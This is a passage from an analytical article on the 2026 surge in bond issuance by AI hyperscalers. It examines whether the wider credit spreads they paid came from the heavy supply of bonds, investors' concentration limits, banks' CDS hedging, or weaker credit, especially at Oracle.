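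Even a small effect would add up across the market if it lasted. An extra 3.8 basis points would cost Aon about $5 million a year on its $13.5 billion. Companies sold roughly $1.36 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the United States in the first seven months of 2026, Axios reported, including $132 billion by the hyperscalers. An extra 3.8 basis points on the remaining $1.23 trillion would cost the other borrowers about $467 million a year, nearly as much as the $488 million the spread premium would cost the hyperscalers on their bonds.

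## How did the volume of AI borrowing push spreads up?

In 2026 the largest AI companies sold bonds faster than their usual buyers could take them without owning too much of one company's debt. Banks, insurers and industrial companies still borrowed at narrow spreads, so the market as a whole was not short of money. But AI issuers were running short of investors who were willing and allowed to lend them more, and they had to offer wider spreads to attract others. Spreads can widen in this way even if nobody expects a default.

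### How much the hyperscalers borrowed

From 2020 to 2024 the five hyperscalers sold about $35 billion of bonds a year, or about $3 billion a month, according to Baynes. In the first seven months of 2026 they sold $132 billion, or about $19 billion a month. Chief Investment Officer published the yearly figures alongside the companies' capital spending, and they show a sudden increase.

| Year | Bonds sold | Share of US investment-grade supply | Capital spending |
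|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50bn | 4% | $97bn |
| 2021 | $41.7bn | 4% | $131bn |
| 2022 | $47.9bn | 6% | $159bn |
| 2023 | $17.2bn | 2% | $154bn |
| 2024 | $20.1bn | 2% | $241bn |
| 2025 | $93.3bn | 6% | $416bn |
| 2026 | $132bn to 31 July | 11% | $777bn (full-year forecast) |
| 2027 | – | – | $1,080bn (forecast) |

Borrowing grew even faster than spending, with bond sales rising from 8% of the companies' capital spending in 2024 to 22% in 2025. Analysts expect capital spending to stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030, so investors have little reason to treat the bond sales as temporary.

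### Why other totals are larger

Goldman Sachs counted $194 billion of hyperscaler bonds by the start of August, while Vanguard counted $132 billion. Vanguard's total includes only bonds in US dollars and matches the sum of the companies' five large dollar bond sales up to July: $25 billion from Oracle, $20 billion from Alphabet, $37 billion from Amazon, $25 billion from Meta in April and another $25 billion from Amazon.

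Baynes says that the $132 billion includes one offering of roughly $53 billion. That was Amazon's March sale in dollars and euros combined, which Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes* puts at $53.8 billion. However, the $132 billion total adds up only if it includes just the dollar part of that sale.

Goldman's figure also includes bonds in other currencies. *Bond voyage* (2026), by the British fund manager Aviva Investors, puts the hyperscalers' sales at roughly $170 billion by 26 June, more than a third of it in currencies other than the dollar. Amazon's July sale would bring the total to $195 billion, almost exactly Goldman's figure.

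Totals also depend on which companies they cover. The Australian investment newsletter Firstlinks (2026) published a count of about $240 billion up to 9 July, including $25 billion each from Nvidia and SpaceX. Without those two companies, the total is $190 billion. By 13 October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had sold more than $228 billion of bonds in seven currencies, according to LSEG data cited by IB Interview Questions (2026), a site for people applying for finance jobs. Nearly all of the increase since July came from Alphabet's August sales in American and Australian dollars and Amazon's September sale in sterling.

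Some counts include debt that the companies do not owe directly. In 2025 Meta financed its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana with $27.3 billion of debt issued by Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle that it owns jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, IFR reported. Vanguard's total for that year is $93.3 billion, or $120.6 billion with Beignet's debt added. LPL Financial's *AI's New Frontier* (2026) gives $121 billion for the same five companies, probably because it includes that debt.

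Estimates of all AI-related borrowing in 2026, which include chipmakers, data-centre developers and utilities, run from about $300 billion to $570 billion. Wells Fargo expected up to $350 billion of investment-grade bonds from technology-related companies, according to the British fund researcher RSMR (2026). Morgan Stanley's estimate of $400 billion covers hyperscalers and related infrastructure, according to Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026).

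By August, Goldman had counted nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt, only about 40% of it from hyperscalers. Amanda Lynam, the bank's head of credit strategy research, said borrowers were also using the junk-bond and loan markets. Investment-grade funds will never buy most of that debt, so the narrower totals, together with the debt of vehicles like Beignet, are more useful for explaining the spread premium.

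Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had borrowed about $320 billion by September, including borrowing through data-centre vehicles, according to 卜淑情's *高盛警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. The companies' own bonds in all currencies totalled roughly $250 billion by then, which leaves about $70 billion for the vehicles. The vehicles' share would be larger if Cembalest counted only dollar bonds.

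### The forecasts for 2027

The Goldman forecast that Reuters cited in September, a 60% rise to $420 billion in 2027, implies about $262 billion of hyperscaler borrowing in 2026. Goldman's analysts first forecast capital spending and then estimate how much of it the companies will borrow. Lynam gave the borrowed share as 27% in 2025, about 33% in 2026 and 35% in 2027, when she expected it to peak. Goldman's capital-spending forecast for 2027 was close to $1.2 trillion, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026), so:

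*35% × $1.2 trillion = $420 billion*

The $420 billion estimate depends on the spending forecast. The same share of the $1.08 trillion that other analysts expected would be $378 billion. The estimate also excludes project finance and data-centre deals, which Lynam expected to add $300 billion in 2027.

Goldman credit trader Jeffrey Papai gave a lower estimate in September, expecting hyperscalers and chipmakers to sell about $340 billion of bonds in 2027. Papai stressed that this was a rough extrapolation, not the bank's official forecast. The estimate seems to cover only dollar bonds, because Papai assumed that hyperscalers would raise 70% of their money in dollars, down from about 80%. Applying that 70% share to the higher forecast of $420 billion gives $294 billion. Adding the $50 billion to $75 billion that Papai expected from chipmakers brings the total to between $344 billion and $369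 billion, so the two forecasts are closer than they look.

Papai reached the figure differently, assuming capital spending of only $930 billion and a borrowed share of 37.5%. Those assumptions, as 卜淑情 lists them, produce $294 billion to $319 billion, somewhat less than the published $340 billion. The estimate is a good guide to the scale of the borrowing but not to its exact amount.

Investors will have to fund nearly all of this with new money. When a bond matures, its owner can lend the cash back to the same company without owning more of its debt. Banks borrow heavily, but about $180 billion of their bonds mature in 2027 and 2028, so they can sell many new bonds to existing lenders without asking them to increase their holdings. Amazon and Alphabet cannot, because hyperscalers and chipmakers have only about $45 billion of bonds maturing in those two years.

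### Limits on what one investor may hold

Lynam estimated that the hyperscalers could add about $2 trillion of debt and still have the finances of an investment-grade company, but that the US investment-grade market could comfortably absorb only about a quarter of that.

Lynam compared the hyperscalers with banks. The three largest issuers in Bloomberg's US corporate index are American banks, and none has more than $175 billion of bonds in the index or makes up more than 2.3% of it. The five hyperscalers could sell another $510 billion of bonds before they all reached that size. At about $294 billion of dollar bonds a year, that would take less than two years.

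The $510 billion is not a strict limit, and some of Lynam's clients thought it was on the high side. They own far more shares in technology companies than in banks, and some add up AI exposure across their whole institution. They also treat a thirty-year bond as a bigger commitment than a five-year one, and AI issuers sell many long bonds.

Concentration limits stop a single failure from doing too much damage, so they apply even when the investor thinks the company is unlikely to fail. Zach Ablon of Goldman said that clients have limits for individual companies, though the rules vary. MSCI noted that banks buy credit-default swaps on the hyperscalers to stay below their own limits, and that this protection has become more expensive.

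Ablon also gave the best evidence that large buyers were pulling back. In the first quarter of 2026, about 15 insurers each ordered $50 million or more of the thirty-year bonds in some of the larger AI sales. Towards the end of the second quarter, only about half as many did. Seven missing orders of that size would total at least $350 million, or about 8% of the $4.5 billion that Alphabet borrowed for thirty years in August. Besides the limits, Ablon mentioned the bonds' poor performance and rising capital spending as possible reasons, but Goldman Sachs did not ask each insurer why it stayed away.

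### Adding a data centre's debt to its tenant's

Counting a data-centre vehicle's debt towards the technology company behind it, as Loren Moran described, makes sense because of the leases. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on the Hyperion financing and on one for an Oracle-backed campus in Michigan, the technology company in such deals rents the whole site until the bonds mature. It also guarantees either the rent or part of the building's value at the end of the lease.

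The vehicle then repays its bonds out of Meta's rent, and an investor who owns both Meta's bonds and the vehicle's would lose on both if Meta failed. Counting them separately would defeat the purpose of the limit. The case for adding the debts together is weaker if the guarantee is weaker or there are several tenants, and investors may disagree about whether to do so.

In a hypothetical example, a $10 billion fund may hold at most 3% of its assets, or $300 million, in one company's debt. It owns $220 million of bonds from a technology company, Cedar, and $60 million from a vehicle whose data centre Cedar rents and guarantees. The fund's risk managers then decide to count both holdings towards the limit for Cedar.

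| Invented figures | Vehicle counted separately | Vehicle counted with Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's own bonds | $220m | $220m |
| Vehicle's bonds | – | $60m |
| Total counted towards the limit | $220m (2.2%) | $280m (2.8%) |
| Room left below 3% | $80m | $20m |
| Room left in 100 such funds | $8bn | $2bn |

Suppose Cedar now wants to sell $5 billion of ten-year bonds, and these 100 funds would buy them at a spread of 80 basis points. The funds could have bought the full $5 billion under the old rule, but they can buy only $2 billion under the new one. Cedar has to sell the other $3 billion to investors who own little of its debt but prefer other bonds, and they will buy only at a spread of 95 basis points.

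All buyers of a tranche get the same spread, so Cedar pays 95 basis points on the whole $5 billion. The extra 15 basis points cost it $7.5 million a year. The 100 funds would have accepted a lower spread, and none of the investors has changed its opinion of Cedar's ability to repay.

A fund at its limit can also make room by selling some of its older Cedar bonds. That raises their spread, and because buyers compare new bonds with old ones, Cedar also has to offer a higher spread on its next bond. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) listed this kind of selling, by investors who wanted cash for cheaper new bonds, among the pressures on technology companies' spreads in July. Withdrawals from a fund can also lead it to sell. If the fund in the example shrank by 7% without selling any Cedar bonds, its $280 million holding would exceed the limit.

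The weak point in this explanation is that it lacks figures for investors' actual limits. Moran, Ablon, MUFG and Matt Brill of Invesco all mentioned such limits, but none said how many investors had reached theirs or how much the vehicles' debt had contributed.

### Surprise sales and the gain from waiting

Investors who still have room to buy may wait if they expect a company to return soon with a better offer. Those who waited for Alphabet's later sale in 2026 got a higher spread. Its thirty-year bonds had a spread of 83 basis points in February and an estimated 118 in August. An investor who held Treasury bonds for those six months gave up about $4.15 of spread on each $1,000, but the August bonds pay about $3.50 more every year for thirty years.

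A much smaller change would have been enough. By waiting three months, a buyer of Alphabet's thirty-year bonds at 118 basis points gives up a quarter of a year's spread, or $2.95 per $1,000. Each extra basis point of spread lowers the price of a thirty-year bond by about $1.30. So the buyer does better by waiting if the spread is likely to widen by more than:

*$2.95 ÷ $1.30 ≈ 2.3 basis points*

For a five-year bond with a spread of 55 basis points, the figure is about 3.4. Investors who expect more supply therefore have more reason to delay buying long bonds, where demand for AI debt was weakest.

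The surprise sales that Nick Elfner complained about make the problem worse. Investors can plan for a large borrowing programme when managers give clear guidance, but after a surprise they demand a higher spread the next time, because similar bonds could soon be sold at a lower price. BNY thought it reasonable to attribute some of the widening to this fear of being "immediately burned by hyperscalers returning to market".

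Banks that leave large technology deals out of their weekly forecasts have little reason to warn investors about them. Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at DoubleLine, explained that a higher forecast would reveal the bank's role and might lead investors to cut their holdings in advance, 李 reported. Omitting a deal helps the bank sell it, but makes it harder for investors to trust later forecasts of low issuance.

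On 3 August, Lynam suggested that issuers could reassure investors by committing not to return to the bond market for the next few quarters. Alphabet made such a promise three days later and still paid a large concession.

Higher borrowing costs normally lead companies to borrow less, which limits the rise in spreads, but the hyperscalers have hardly reacted. TwentyFour Asset Management compared their borrowing costs of 5.5% to 7% with a return on invested capital that had averaged 17.75% over 20 years, and concluded that a widening of about 30 basis points was unlikely to change their plans. The past return includes advertising, software and online shopping, and data centres may earn much less. But if managers expect anything close to that return, they won't cut their borrowing, and spreads will have to widen until investors buy the bonds.

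TwentyFour also noted that Microsoft had not yet used the bond market to finance its spending for 2026 and 2027. In the summer, investors could therefore expect another very large issuer, even if Alphabet and Amazon kept their promises.

Waiting does not always work, though. In September, Papai recommended buying AI bonds to hold for one or two months, because he expected only one more senior hyperscaler sale and a few data-centre deals before the end of the year. He advised selling into any rally, ahead of the supply expected in 2027. A trader could therefore like the bonds in October and dislike them in January without any change in the companies' finances.

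Ablon described a bigger risk for investors who wait. He could imagine hyperscalers' spreads narrowing a lot if capital spending rose more slowly, since the companies would need to sell fewer bonds. Investors worried mainly about default might react differently to a slowdown, because it could mean AI was earning less than the companies had hoped.

### What index funds must buy

An active manager can judge the price of a heavy borrower's new bonds and decline to buy them. Funds that track an index have less freedom to wait or refuse, because a company's weight in the index grows with its debt. SEI's *Big tech's AI debt and "the bums problem"* uses an old nickname for this feature, which gives the heaviest borrowers the largest weights.

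In August, Amazon made up 1.4% of Bloomberg's US corporate index, the fifth-largest weight of any issuer, and Oracle was eighth with 1.3%. The index is worth $7.5 trillion, so it holds about $105 billion of Amazon's bonds and $98 billion of Oracle's. A further $25 billion sale by Amazon would raise its weight by roughly a third of a percentage point.

The five hyperscalers' combined share of the index rose from 2.67% at the end of 2024 to 4.85% by late November, according to the consultancy bfinance in Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors*. Their share of the index's interest-rate risk was higher, at 6.3%, because their bonds had an average duration of 8.4 years, compared with 6.4 for the whole index.

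Index funds should reduce the spread premium, since they buy AI bonds regardless of price. Aviva Investors' *AI boom highlights a flawed bond market* (2026) argues that this interferes with the market's ability to find the right price. It favours active management or a cap on each issuer's weight. Aviva runs active funds, which compete with index funds for clients.

Some junk-bond indexes already cap issuers at 2% or 3%, Lynam said, but the main investment-grade ones do not. A 2% cap would not affect Amazon at its current weight and would reduce the largest bank's weight first. If Amazon later grew past the cap, index funds would stop adding its bonds, and the company would have to persuade a larger number of active investors to buy.

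The automatic demand is also too small to absorb the supply. The two main exchange-traded funds that track this Bloomberg index have $3.8 billion between them and would need to buy only about $13 million of a $25 billion bond sale. Many more funds follow broader indexes that include the same bonds. But exchange-traded funds of every kind own only about 8% of the corporate and foreign bonds counted in the Federal Reserve's financial accounts, so most of a large sale has to go to insurers, pension funds and others who can choose not to buy.

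### Is the change big enough to matter?

Preston Peacock, who runs ICE's index business, told Chief Investment Officer that technology companies' bonds were "far from levels" that would fundamentally change how people look at corporate bonds. He said the bonds of all technology companies made up about 4.5% of ICE's global index of corporate and high-yield debt, with a face value just under $900 billion.

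The share looks small partly because the index is so broad, covering junk bonds and bonds from other countries. If $900 billion is 4.5% of the index, the total is about $20 trillion. The sector's share of Bloomberg's US investment-grade index is more than twice as large, but the article gives two different values for the sector, $805 billion in August in one passage and $1.65 trillion, "about half the size of the banking sector", in another.

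The $1.65 trillion figure must be for bank bonds and the $805 billion figure for technology bonds, which fits the technology sector being about half as large as banking. If technology bonds were worth $1.65 trillion, bank bonds would be worth $3.3 trillion, or 44% of the whole index. The face value of technology bonds in Bloomberg's index, $891 billion, also fits the lower figure, since many older bonds with low coupons trade below face value.

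Technology bonds are worth $805 billion, nearly 11% of the index. Their value rose 27.8% from the end of 2024, or about $175 billion, while the whole index grew 10.3%, or about $700 billion. Technology therefore accounted for about a quarter of the index's growth. Even so, Bloomberg's Nick Gendron said AI borrowing had barely changed the index's overall duration, maturity or yield, which supports Peacock's view of the market as a whole.

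AI issuers make up a much larger share of the highest-rated bonds. MetLife Investment Management estimated that AI-linked issuers, including Nvidia, made up 34.6% of Bloomberg's index of AA corporate bonds, up from 0.6% in 2020, Hedgeweek reported. An investor who buys mainly AA bonds can't easily replace Amazon or Alphabet with another company of the same quality, so after lending to both, the investor may have to buy lower-rated bonds to avoid more AI debt.

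Peacock was describing the bonds investors already own, but spreads on new bonds depend more on how much new debt investors are being asked to buy. By Ablon's count, AI companies and others financing AI issued 18% of new US investment-grade bonds in the first seven months of 2026, up from 1% in 2024. A company that makes up less than 2% of an index can still try to sell more bonds in one day than its regular buyers have room for.

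The amounts borrowed in each currency help explain why Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds did worse than their euro bonds. By August, hyperscalers had added $120 billion to the dollar index in 2026, net of repayments, but only €22 billion to the euro index, where they made up 1.2%, according to Karoui's research for PIMCO (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The comparison covers only two issuers, but a difference in supply can explain the gap between their dollar and euro bonds, unlike a general fear of default.

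Karoui also measured the share of each market made up of bonds whose spreads had widened by more than 30 basis points relative to the index within two months. That share reached its highest level since the tariff shock of April 2025 in the dollar market but barely moved in the euro market. The measure covers every sector, so some of the increase probably came from software companies and others with their own problems.

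## Did the premium also reflect weaker credit?

Oracle's premium did reflect weaker credit. By October 2026 the price of insurance against an Oracle default had reached a record, and S&P had cut the company's rating to one step above junk. Oracle's bonds alone may have accounted for nearly all of the extra spread that AI issuers added to the investment-grade index. The evidence for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta is weaker. Insuring their debt also became more expensive, but many of the buyers of that insurance were banks that wanted to do more business with these companies.

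### What each explanation predicts

The buyer of a credit-default swap (CDS) pays a yearly fee, quoted in basis points of the amount insured, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. A bond's spread pays investors for the same risk, so the two should be close. If a company's five-year bonds have a spread of 80 basis points and its five-year CDS costs 60, an investor who buys both keeps 20 basis points a year with hardly any risk from default. If enough investors did this, the gap would close. But they need cash to buy the bonds, so a gap can last when bonds are plentiful. Traders call the CDS price minus the bond spread the basis, which is −20 basis points in this example.

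| Cause of the premium | Bond spreads | CDS prices | Companies most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many bonds | Widen | Rise less | The heaviest borrowers |
| Weaker credit | Widen | Rise about as much | Those with the weakest finances |
| Banks hedging their exposure | Widen less | Rise | Those that do the most business with banks |

The causes overlap because every large bond sale also adds to the company's debts. If the company failed, its existing lenders would share what was left with more creditors.

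S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) compared the bond and CDS markets in April. Meta's basis ranged from 0 to −37 basis points, so its five-year bonds almost always paid more than its CDS cost, as the supply explanation predicts. But the gap was fairly stable and the two prices moved in the same direction, so something other than a glut of bonds must have been moving them both.

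Oracle's basis varied about twice as much, from −50 to +18. At the upper end, insuring Oracle's debt cost more than the extra yield on its bonds, which a surplus of bonds can't explain. But these figures predate the summer's large sales, so they don't cover the months when demand for AI bonds weakened most.

### Slok's argument from bank CDS

Dealers, the banks that trade bonds, may be left holding part of a large new bond sale and buy CDS to protect themselves. Their purchases could raise CDS prices even if the borrower's finances were unchanged. In mid-September, Torsten Slok responded to this objection in Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story* by comparing hyperscalers' rising CDS prices with banks' steady ones.

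Banks sell more bonds than any other industry, so if hedging by dealers were the cause, the price of insuring banks' debt should have risen too. Slok therefore blamed the hyperscalers' own finances, Chief Investment Officer reported. In a July post for Apollo (2026), he had already linked the rise to doubts about how quickly AI spending would pay off and how companies would finance it.

Slok is probably right about dealers' inventories. BNY found in August that dealers were net short of corporate bonds, meaning they had sold more than they owned, so overall they had no large unsold stock to insure. The data combine all issuers, though, so dealers could still have held many hyperscaler bonds while being short of others.

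But banks also use CDS to hedge loans and derivatives. When Alphabet sells bonds in euros, for example, it may arrange a swap with a bank to turn the payments into dollars. If exchange rates then move in the bank's favour, Alphabet owes the bank money, and the bank counts that exposure towards its limit for Alphabet. Buying CDS frees up room under the limit, so the bank can do more business with the company. Matt Mandell of Bank of America said that much of the demand for hyperscaler CDS came from the teams that manage this exposure, called credit valuation adjustment (CVA) desks, according to The Star's *Hyperscaler debt flood fuels derivatives bonanza* (2026). Oxford Law Blogs concluded that these purchases reflect regulatory limits more than any judgement of the companies' credit. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global also told IFR he had heard that many banks were hedging credit they had extended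 to technology companies.

Slok's comparison doesn't rule out this kind of hedging. Banks have dealt extensively with one another for decades, while their exposure to hyperscalers was growing fast. CVA desks would therefore have bought more protection on Amazon and Alphabet without needing more on other banks, so bank CDS would have stayed steady.

The market is also small enough for a few large buyers to move it. In February, contracts covered a net $895 million of Alphabet's debt and $687 million of Meta's, and six dealers quoted prices for Alphabet, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Alphabet's August bond sale was 28 times as large as the amount insured in February. But trading volume for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together reached $4.6 billion in the first quarter, six times the figure a year earlier.

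Meta's CDS price in May looks like the result of such buying. Insuring Meta's debt for five years cost 73 basis points, compared with 52 for an index of North American investment-grade companies, even though Meta's rating was about four steps above the index average. Andrew Weinberg of the hedge fund firm Saba Capital Management called selling this protection the best opportunity in AA-rated CDS "in a very long time".

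Funds that sell protection naturally say it is overpriced. Meta's CDS spread reached a record in October, presumably above 73 basis points, so a fund that sold protection in May would have had a paper loss by then. Either investors had become more worried about Meta or banks had kept buying protection.

Expensive CDS can also affect bonds. S&P Global (2026) listed trading pressures in the CDS market among the causes of wider spreads. Banks' hedging may therefore have added to the premium AI issuers paid, even where investors had not become more worried about their finances.

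### The jump in October

In mid-October, Goldman Sachs trader Jeffrey Papai put five-year CDS at a record 261 basis points for Oracle and a record 136 for Broadcom, according to 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！1500億美元融資潮恐衝擊信用債市* (2026). Oracle's CDS then jumped 26 basis points overnight to 288, Reuters reported on 15 October in *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, published by KSL. Reuters also reported records for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, at much lower levels that it did not specify, but did not list Microsoft.

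A CDS price implies a probability of default:

*yearly probability of default ≈ CDS price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default*

Traders usually assume that lenders would lose 60% of what they are owed in a default. Dividing Oracle's 2.88% by 60% gives a default probability of 4.8% a year, or about 22% over five years. The same method gives a five-year probability of roughly 60% for CoreWeave, a data-centre operator whose CDS cost more than 1,000 basis points. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quoted a similar estimate from the Economist, of above 60%.

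| Company | Date | Five-year CDS, in basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 15 October | more than 1,000 | about 60% or more |
| SoftBank, a Japanese AI investor | 15 October | 424 | 31% |
| Oracle | 15 October | 288 | 22% |
| Broadcom | mid-October | 136 | 11% |
| Meta | May | 73 | 6% |
| North American index | May | 52 | 4% |

These percentages overstate the actual risk of default because sellers of protection want a profit for taking the risk, and hedging by banks pushes prices up further. Few investors would have put Oracle's chance of default by 2031 at one in five.

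The ranking of CDS prices fits the credit explanation better than the supply one. Amazon had sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026 and Alphabet about $80 billion, counting all currencies, against $25 billion for Oracle, according to Matt Brill of Invesco in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026). If the amount of new debt determined CDS prices, Amazon's would have been the highest of the three. Instead, Oracle's was much higher, and Oracle had the weakest finances. Brill listed no foreign-currency bonds for Oracle, so banks probably did not buy so much protection on it because of currency swaps. They may have had other exposure to hedge, such as loans to data centres that Oracle rents.

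The timing also suggests that investors were worried about credit. Oracle's CDS rose during a lull in big AI bond sales, when spreads usually narrow. At the same time, CoreWeave's shares fell 15% in a day and its bonds due in 2032 dropped to 77 cents on the dollar. Dimauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, reported that investors were insuring against defaults by indebted companies, including CoreWeave and Oracle. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* likewise attributed the heavy trading to investors seeking protection in case the AI boom reversed.

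One supply-based explanation remains possible. About $150 billion of financing for AI chips was in preparation, and banks or investors expecting to take part may have bought protection early.

### How much of the premium came from Oracle?

Oracle may explain most of the 2 to 2.5 basis points that Papai's nine AI companies added to the index's spread. It made up about 1.3% of Bloomberg's US corporate index in August. If its bonds had an average spread equal to its CDS price of 261 basis points, compared with about 76 for the rest of the market, then:

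*effect of removing Oracle = 1.3% × (261 − 76) ≈ 2.4 basis points*

Oracle's bond spreads can differ from its CDS price. If the gap between them, known as the basis, was within the range S&P Global observed earlier, the bonds had a spread of 243 to 311 basis points, and removing them would narrow the index by 2.2 to 3.1 basis points. Even 2.2 basis points would be nearly as large as the effect of all nine companies.

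The other eight would then have paid about the market's average spread. That is still worse than their ratings would suggest, and worse than in October 2025, when the nine together paid roughly 13 basis points less than other companies. But a single company would account for most of the move from a discount to a premium.

The same may not be true of the 37-point gap Reuters reported in September. Oracle's CDS was probably cheaper then, and Goldman's average may cover different companies.

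Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from bond prices in August. The spreads of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had been fairly flat and stayed at or below the average for AA-rated bonds since the start of 2025. The article attributed the fear in the market to Oracle.

That comparison makes the other four companies look slightly better than it should. AI-linked companies make up about a third of Bloomberg's index of AA corporate bonds, and the AA index in the comparison probably includes many of the same companies. If so, the four were partly compared with themselves. A single average can also hide wider spreads on long bonds, where Alphabet's spread came close to those of BBB borrowers.

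### Debt, earnings and cash

Brill calculated that the hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their EBITDA by $323 billion. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, or roughly what a business earns before it pays its lenders and taxes and replaces equipment.

The companies owe the extra $365 billion of debt only once, but they earn the extra $323 billion of EBITDA every year for as long as profits hold up. At an interest rate of 6%, the new debt costs about $22 billion a year, or 7% of the additional EBITDA, so on this measure the companies can easily afford it.

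But EBITDA leaves out capital spending, the hyperscalers' largest new cost. Their annual capital spending is forecast to rise from $241 billion in 2024 to $777 billion in 2026. That increase of $536 billion is $213 billion more than the increase in their annual EBITDA. AI chips also wear out or become outdated within years, so the companies must keep buying them to maintain their earnings.

Brill expects the group's free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, to reach about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Until then the companies have to borrow, sell shares or use up their cash. The forecast assumes that capital spending will grow more slowly and operating cash flow will rise. Projections that Brill cites have EBITDA growing 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it. If AI services earn less than projected, the companies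 will need to borrow for longer.

Brill's debt figure is probably a little low because he seems to have left out Microsoft's $25 billion debt sale in October. He wrote on 30 November that the company had not issued debt in 2026. Special-purpose vehicles had also borrowed on the companies' behalf.

Montgomery Investment Management gave a more worrying figure, saying the hyperscalers' gross leverage (total debt divided by EBITDA) had doubled in six months from 0.9 to 1.8. This is hard to reconcile with Brill's numbers. If leverage starts at 0.9, adding $365 billion of debt and $323 billion of EBITDA, a ratio of 1.13, cannot raise it above 1.13. If EBITDA had started at $500 billion, for example, leverage would have risen only to about 1.0. Montgomery may have included leases, or taken a simple average in which heavily indebted Oracle counts as much as Alphabet.

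Shareholders reacted more strongly than lenders to the loss of free cash flow. Technology shares fell after Alphabet's results in July, but credit spreads moved only modestly, according to MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026). MSCI judged the risk of default "extremely remote" for hyperscalers in general, except Oracle.

MSCI also found that, from late July, spreads tended to widen when share prices fell at every hyperscaler except Apple, which MSCI includes in the group. Such a strong link is more typical of junk bonds, whose owners watch the value of the business because they worry about default. But it doesn't prove that investors worried about Alphabet defaulting. When Alphabet raised its spending forecast, shareholders expected lower cash flow and bondholders expected more bonds, so its shares and bonds could both fall without any change in the risk of default.

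### What the rating agencies did

S&P cut Oracle to BBB- in July, the clearest official sign of weaker credit. One more cut would remove Oracle's bonds from the investment-grade indexes and force many funds to sell them. Investors who buy the bonds now will want some compensation for the losses that forced selling could cause, even if Oracle never misses a payment.

Analysts at Moody's described a milder change at the hyperscalers as a group, writing in July that most still had very strong credit measures but that the structure of their balance sheets was shifting materially (quoted in Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*, 2026). Fitch had a stable outlook for Amazon, meaning it did not expect to change the rating soon.

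Each rating covers a range of credit quality, so Alphabet or Amazon could take on a good deal of debt before an agency downgraded it. A somewhat wider spread at an unchanged rating could therefore reflect slightly weaker credit.

### Are the fears overblown?

Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thought they might be, citing low debt and rising earnings. Brill's totals for the hyperscalers as a group support both reasons. J.P. Morgan earns fees from selling such bonds, but others can check the figures.

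Betancourt's reply doesn't fully answer Slok, because even a slightly higher risk of default costs bondholders money. If doubts about Alphabet's credit widened the spread on a thirty-year bond by 20 basis points, the bond's price would fall by about 2.6%, so an investor could agree with Betancourt about default and still ask for a higher spread.

Nick Elfner attributed the wider spreads to both the risk of deteriorating credit and the huge volume of new bonds, in remarks that 李 relayed on 1 September. According to MUFG, analysts at S&P Global likewise attributed the rise in hyperscalers' CDS to the scale and length of AI spending as well as the amount of debt.

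Investors' demands support Elfner's view. Brill reported that they were increasingly looking for faster repayment, finished data centres rather than ones under construction, stronger leases and more collateral. Collateral and lease protections matter mainly if a tenant or borrower runs into trouble, whereas an investor whose only concern was owning too many AI bonds would want a higher spread or fewer bonds. These demands apply chiefly to data-centre financing, so they are weaker evidence about the unsecured bonds that Alphabet and Amazon sell.

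### Which companies' credit weakened?

The premium reflected both supply and weaker credit, but the proportions differed greatly between issuers. Oracle's rating cut and CDS price both indicate weaker credit, and it had sold far fewer bonds than Amazon or Alphabet, so supply probably explains only a small part of its spread.

Broadcom's CDS cost less than half as much as Oracle's but nearly twice what Meta's had in May, and Bank of America had lowered its recommendation on Broadcom's debt to neutral in August because of concerns about the company's borrowing, according to 李. Some of the later rise in the CDS price may have been early hedging, since Broadcom's projects for Anthropic and OpenAI were among the chip financings being prepared. The CDS price reached its record after the September reports, so it is uncertain how much weaker credit had added to Broadcom's spread by the time of those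 reports.

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in 2026, but the company also raised nearly $85 billion in June by selling shares, including to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up*). That was more than the $45 billion of dollar bonds it sold during the year. Alphabet never has to repay the money from the share sale, and shareholders would lose it before bondholders lost anything.

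Alphabet's bond prices also suggest a supply problem. Between February and August, the spread on its forty-year bonds rose more than the spread on its five-year notes, and insurers and pension funds already owned the most AI debt at long maturities. Investors may have doubted Alphabet's long-term prospects, but they showed much less concern about the next five years.

Amazon's case looks similar. Demand for its dollar bonds fell by half between March and July, and a change in the company's finances is unlikely to have caused such a fast drop.

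Meta is harder to judge. Its CDS was already expensive for its rating in May, before its shares fell 10% in July over higher AI costs. Banks' hedging probably explains part of the price, and the negative basis on its bonds suggests some pressure from supply. But there are too few recent prices to separate these effects from a loss of confidence in Meta.

Microsoft spent heavily on AI but sold no bonds until late October, and the narrow spread it then paid fits the supply and credit explanations equally well. Investors had not already bought much new Microsoft debt, and a company that has borrowed less is also more likely to repay.

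## Did the split last when AI issuers returned in October and November?

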